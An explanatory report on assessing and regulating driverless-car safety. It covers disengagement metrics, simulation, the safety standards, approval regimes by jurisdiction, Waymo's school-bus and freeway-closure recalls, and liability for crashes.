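During testing, a human driver takes over when the system seems about to make a mistake. California has long required companies to report such interventions, known as disengagements, and the press often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. This is a poor way to compare them. A cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. A company can also improve its figure by testing on empty roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, even though waiting makes testing more dangerous.

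A driver also cannot correct an error they do not notice. In Tempe, the operator took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before the impact, too late for the intervention to serve as a warning. Crash rates from supervised tests also reflect the driver's corrections. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that test cars with a safety driver in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers did, but this does not show how the same software would have done alone.

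Interventions are more useful when examined individually than when counted. A developer can simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, then sort the cases by cause. If fifty interventions happened because the car detected cyclists too late, the developer has found a problem, even if the total number of interventions is falling. Driverless fleets have no safety driver, but developers can study the cars' requests for remote help in the same way. However, these requests cover only the situations that the car recognised as difficult.

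Simulation needs no road miles and can repeat a rare event thousands of times. Waymo reports that its software avoided every simulated fatal crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations were based on real crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, so they cover dangers that human drivers face but not mistakes that only a machine would make. An assessor should also check what input the software received. If the simulator supplied the true position of every road user, the result shows only that the planner works when perception is perfect. Simulation with injected errors, described earlier, comes closer to testing the whole system, but only for errors that the testers anticipated.

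An assessor can test these signals against a company's past recalls by checking, for each recall, whether near misses, interventions or simulated crashes involving the same kind of failure rose in the months before the first incident. If a signal did not rise before most of the recalls, a low value today is weak evidence that the next release is safe.

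## Approving, monitoring and restricting deployed systems

A driverless fleet has no driving record until it is allowed on the road, so the decision to allow its first trips must rest mostly on other evidence. Developers usually organise that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Independent reviewers examine the argument, and an authority grants permission or, in some countries, the company certifies its own vehicle. Once the cars are driving, incident reports show whether the argument was right. If it was wrong, the company or the authority has to restrict the cars until a remedy works.

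### Four standards and one missed pedestrian

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a woman in a dark coat at night because its perception system never reported her. Four standards deal with different parts of this failure.

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. The developer rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt somebody, how often the situation occurs, and how easily a person could still prevent the harm. For a driverless city taxi, hitting a pedestrian at night gets the highest rating, level D, because the collision can kill, the taxi often drives near people at night, and there is no driver to brake. A supervised car would get level C if at least 90% of drivers could prevent the collision. At level D, a common target is less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours, and the car has to detect a fault, such as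 a frozen camera image, in time to respond. If every part works but the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, nothing has malfunctioned, so compliance with the standard is little evidence that the car can detect such pedestrians.

ISO 21448 requires the developer to look for triggering conditions, such as dark clothing under weak street lights, decide how much risk is acceptable, test the known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. The developer must keep looking after release. The developer also chooses the acceptable miss rate, which might be one night encounter in a million in which the car has no reliable track of the person by the time it must brake.

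ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a preliminary specification that ISO may later turn into a full standard. It adds requirements for the machine learning itself. The developer must derive safety requirements for the network, specify what its data must contain, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. In the case of the woman in the dark coat, an assessor could ask how many people in dark coats the night-time training images include, and whether the labellers could see them all.

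UL 4600, an American standard written for vehicles without a human driver, covers the whole safety case. Every claim, such as "the car avoids pedestrians at night", needs an argument and evidence, which an independent assessor has to review. The developer also has to choose indicators that would reveal a false claim, for example the share of pedestrians the car starts tracking too late to brake gently. If that share rises above its limit, part of the safety case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

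None of the four sets a maximum miss rate. Two developers can therefore both comply even if one misses far more pedestrians than the other, so an assessor has to look at the limits each has chosen and the results supporting them.

### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

| Place | Before a driverless car carries the public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets existing standards, none of which tests an ADS's perception as a whole | Performance standards in preparation |
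| California | The company needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and a passenger permit from the utilities commission | In force, with new DMV rules since April 2026 |
| European Union | An approval authority audits the safety concept and tests the vehicle | In force since 2022 |
| UN automated driving regulation | An authority audits the company, examines the safety case and checks tests | Not yet in force |
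| United Kingdom | The government authorises vehicles that drive as safely as careful and competent humans | Act passed in 2024, full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | The industry ministry approves individual models in pilot schemes | First two Level 3 models approved in December 2025 |

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the regulator, NHTSA, usually learns from incidents that a car fails to detect people in dark coats. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports NHTSA's explanation that it does not approve new technologies in advance but investigates possible defects. In Europe, the authority can ask for night-time test results before the first car is sold.

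The European rules for fully automated vehicles include a suggested target of one death per 10 million hours of driving. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through driving alone would take about 750 million miles without a death, so European authorities also have to rely largely on the developer's argument that the vehicle is safe. The 2022 rules limited each vehicle type to small production runs, which reduced the harm a mistaken approval could cause.

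The UN regulation would apply a similar approach in many more countries. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote in June. Such regulations take about six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one could not apply before 2027 even if adopted in June. It would complement UN Regulation 157 on Level 3 motorway systems.

China's first two approvals applied only on designated roads and at limited speeds. One model could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h. Britain planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026, before the full system was in place.

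Early approval cannot catch faults that later software updates introduce. An authority that had approved Waymo's cars in 2024 would not have found the fault behind the school-bus recall, because a software release introduced it in August 2025. European makers must return to the authority when an update affects an approved function, but this protects people only if the maker correctly identifies which functions the update affects.

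### What US regulators require now

The closest thing to a federal perception requirement is the 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that new cars and light trucks must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Carmakers challenged the rule in court, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

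The original deadline was September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light. The delay is still a proposal, although the agency used the word "extends" in the headline of its announcement.

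*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a coalition of safety groups that calls the delay unnecessary, and odd at a time when the government is speeding up driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. NHTSA's technical concern is plausible, because although some cars already stop for a dummy at 25 mph at night, they need more than two and a half times the distance at 45 mph. But the higher speed is also a reason to keep the rule strict, since a pedestrian in a dark coat is more likely to die at 45 mph. The European Union already requires pedestrian braking on all new cars, but its performance tests take place in daylight.

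NHTSA's standing order requires companies with automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance to report crashes. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag deploys, if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. If an automated taxi fails to detect a woman but passes half a metre behind her, its operator does not have to report the near miss.

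Federal plans for closer oversight have moved in both directions:

- In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports.
- In July it exempted Zoox's robotaxi, which doesn't meet parts of eight vehicle standards. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the agency can widen or change what Zoox may do as its technology matures. This resembles a permit more than self-certification does, but it covers one company and, Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) adds, at most 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.
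- NHTSA is also paying for a three-year project to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles. Binding rules are therefore probably years away.

States decide who may drive on their roads, and California uses that power most visibly. Its DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. In October 2023, after the dragging accident, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV impose restrictions narrower than a full suspension and let police cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

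### School buses: violations after the fix

Waymo's cars have a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could now calculate that the car was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Better detection would not have helped, because the cars had already detected the buses and yielded to them.

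Engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected vehicles had new software that prioritized staying stopped over moving out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions. Its safety board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and on 2 December it decided to file a recall.

NHTSA and Austin's schools had pressed Waymo to act before the recall. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October because of a media report. Tanya Topka, head of the agency's defects office, later asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at the times Austin's schools had requested, and whether it would issue a fix and a recall. The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations. According to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases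 since May. Any that happened before the August release must have had a different cause, because Waymo stated in its filing that the recalled behaviour appeared only with that release.

Even after a fix, the same violation can happen for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. A remote worker in Michigan, prompted to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Because the car had correctly stopped before the worker gave the wrong answer, the remedy has to include the remote worker's view, training and instructions.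 It would also help to have a simple rule that a car stopped for a possible school bus stays put until the bus moves or its stop arm folds away.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

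Neither statement shows whether the fix reduced the risk. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the fixed software has now been in use for a year. In a hypothetical case with 25 violations in those two months and 30 in the next ten school months, most violations would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen by about three-quarters. Waymo's figure is also weak evidence because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, and because schools close for the summer.

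Data on how often the cars met a stopped school bus are missing. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested these figures for each vehicle. With them, it could calculate violations per thousand encounters before and after each update. The agency also demanded video of each incident with the car's predictions and planned path overlaid, which would show whether the software had recognised the bus. A company that doesn't answer faces fines of up to $27,874 a day. Even if the violation rate has fallen sharply, the violations after the fix show that the recall did not remove the hazard.

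### Closed freeway lanes: two recalls in five months

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo gave two possible reasons: the software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the zone.

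Waymo stopped freeway driving again and filed a recall in June. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and did not need NHTSA's approval to do so. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledged the recall and reminded Waymo to file eight quarterly progress reports, then three annual ones.

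The problem recurred in the autumn. AutoSpies reports that Waymo's next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes two cases that alarmed state officials. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

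On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere, but it still tests on freeways with people behind the wheel. The Straits Times reports that Waymo filed the second closed-lane recall on 19 November, while the remedy was still in development.

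The June remedy clearly did not solve the problem, but it is harder to judge whether it helped at all. There were 13 listed incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. However, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its fleet had grown by the autumn. Knowing how many closures the cars encountered in each period would allow a fair comparison.

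Philip Koopman welcomed the ban and told The New York Times that it was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The ban was also well aimed, because it removed the dangerous situation before anyone had established the cause and left the city service running. However, the announced conditions do not include a numerical standard. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would have to encounter about 3,000 different closures without entering any.

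The cases need different remedies depending on what the cars perceived:

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The car recognised the bus, then decided it was blocking it | Wrong decision |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | The car stopped and asked, and a remote worker gave the wrong answer | Human recognition error |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | The cars did not recognise the signs | Failure to recognise |
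| Lane closures near San Francisco, May 2026 | Waymo names both causes as possible | Unclear |
| Closed lanes and traffic break, autumn 2026 | Public accounts do not give the cause | Unclear |

Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 also involved wrong decisions. In one, a car detected floodwater and slowed, but then drove into it. In the other, a car stopped obeying an officer's signal once he was out of view. Waymo should be able to tell from its logs whether the unclear cases were failures of detection or wrong decisions. Until the company discloses that, outsiders cannot tell whether the next update should improve how its cars detect cones or how they respond to them.

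### Who answers for a missed pedestrian

When a human is supervising, the driver usually carries most of the responsibility, but the manufacturer may share it. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it. The driver had reached for a dropped phone and was pressing the accelerator. In Benavides v. Tesla, a federal jury in August 2025 assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury held Tesla liable for a defective design even though the driver had a duty to watch the road. This matters for cases like the crashes in poor visibility that NHTSA is investigating.

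Criminal cases have had harsher consequences for the person at the wheel than for the company. The operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the main duties on companies when nobody is driving. One company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a licensed operator is responsible for trips without anyone in charge on board. Regulators will be able to fine these companies or suspend their vehicles. Hiding safety information, such as a high miss rate for pedestrians at night, can be a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies. A 2018 act makes the insurer compensate people hurt by an insured car that was driving itself, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove why the car failed to detect them. The insurer can then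 recover the money from whoever was at fault.

American victims generally have to sue under state law, where proving a defect in a neural network can be expensive. In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A developer could therefore lose a case by refusing to hand over the sensor logs from the seconds before a crash.
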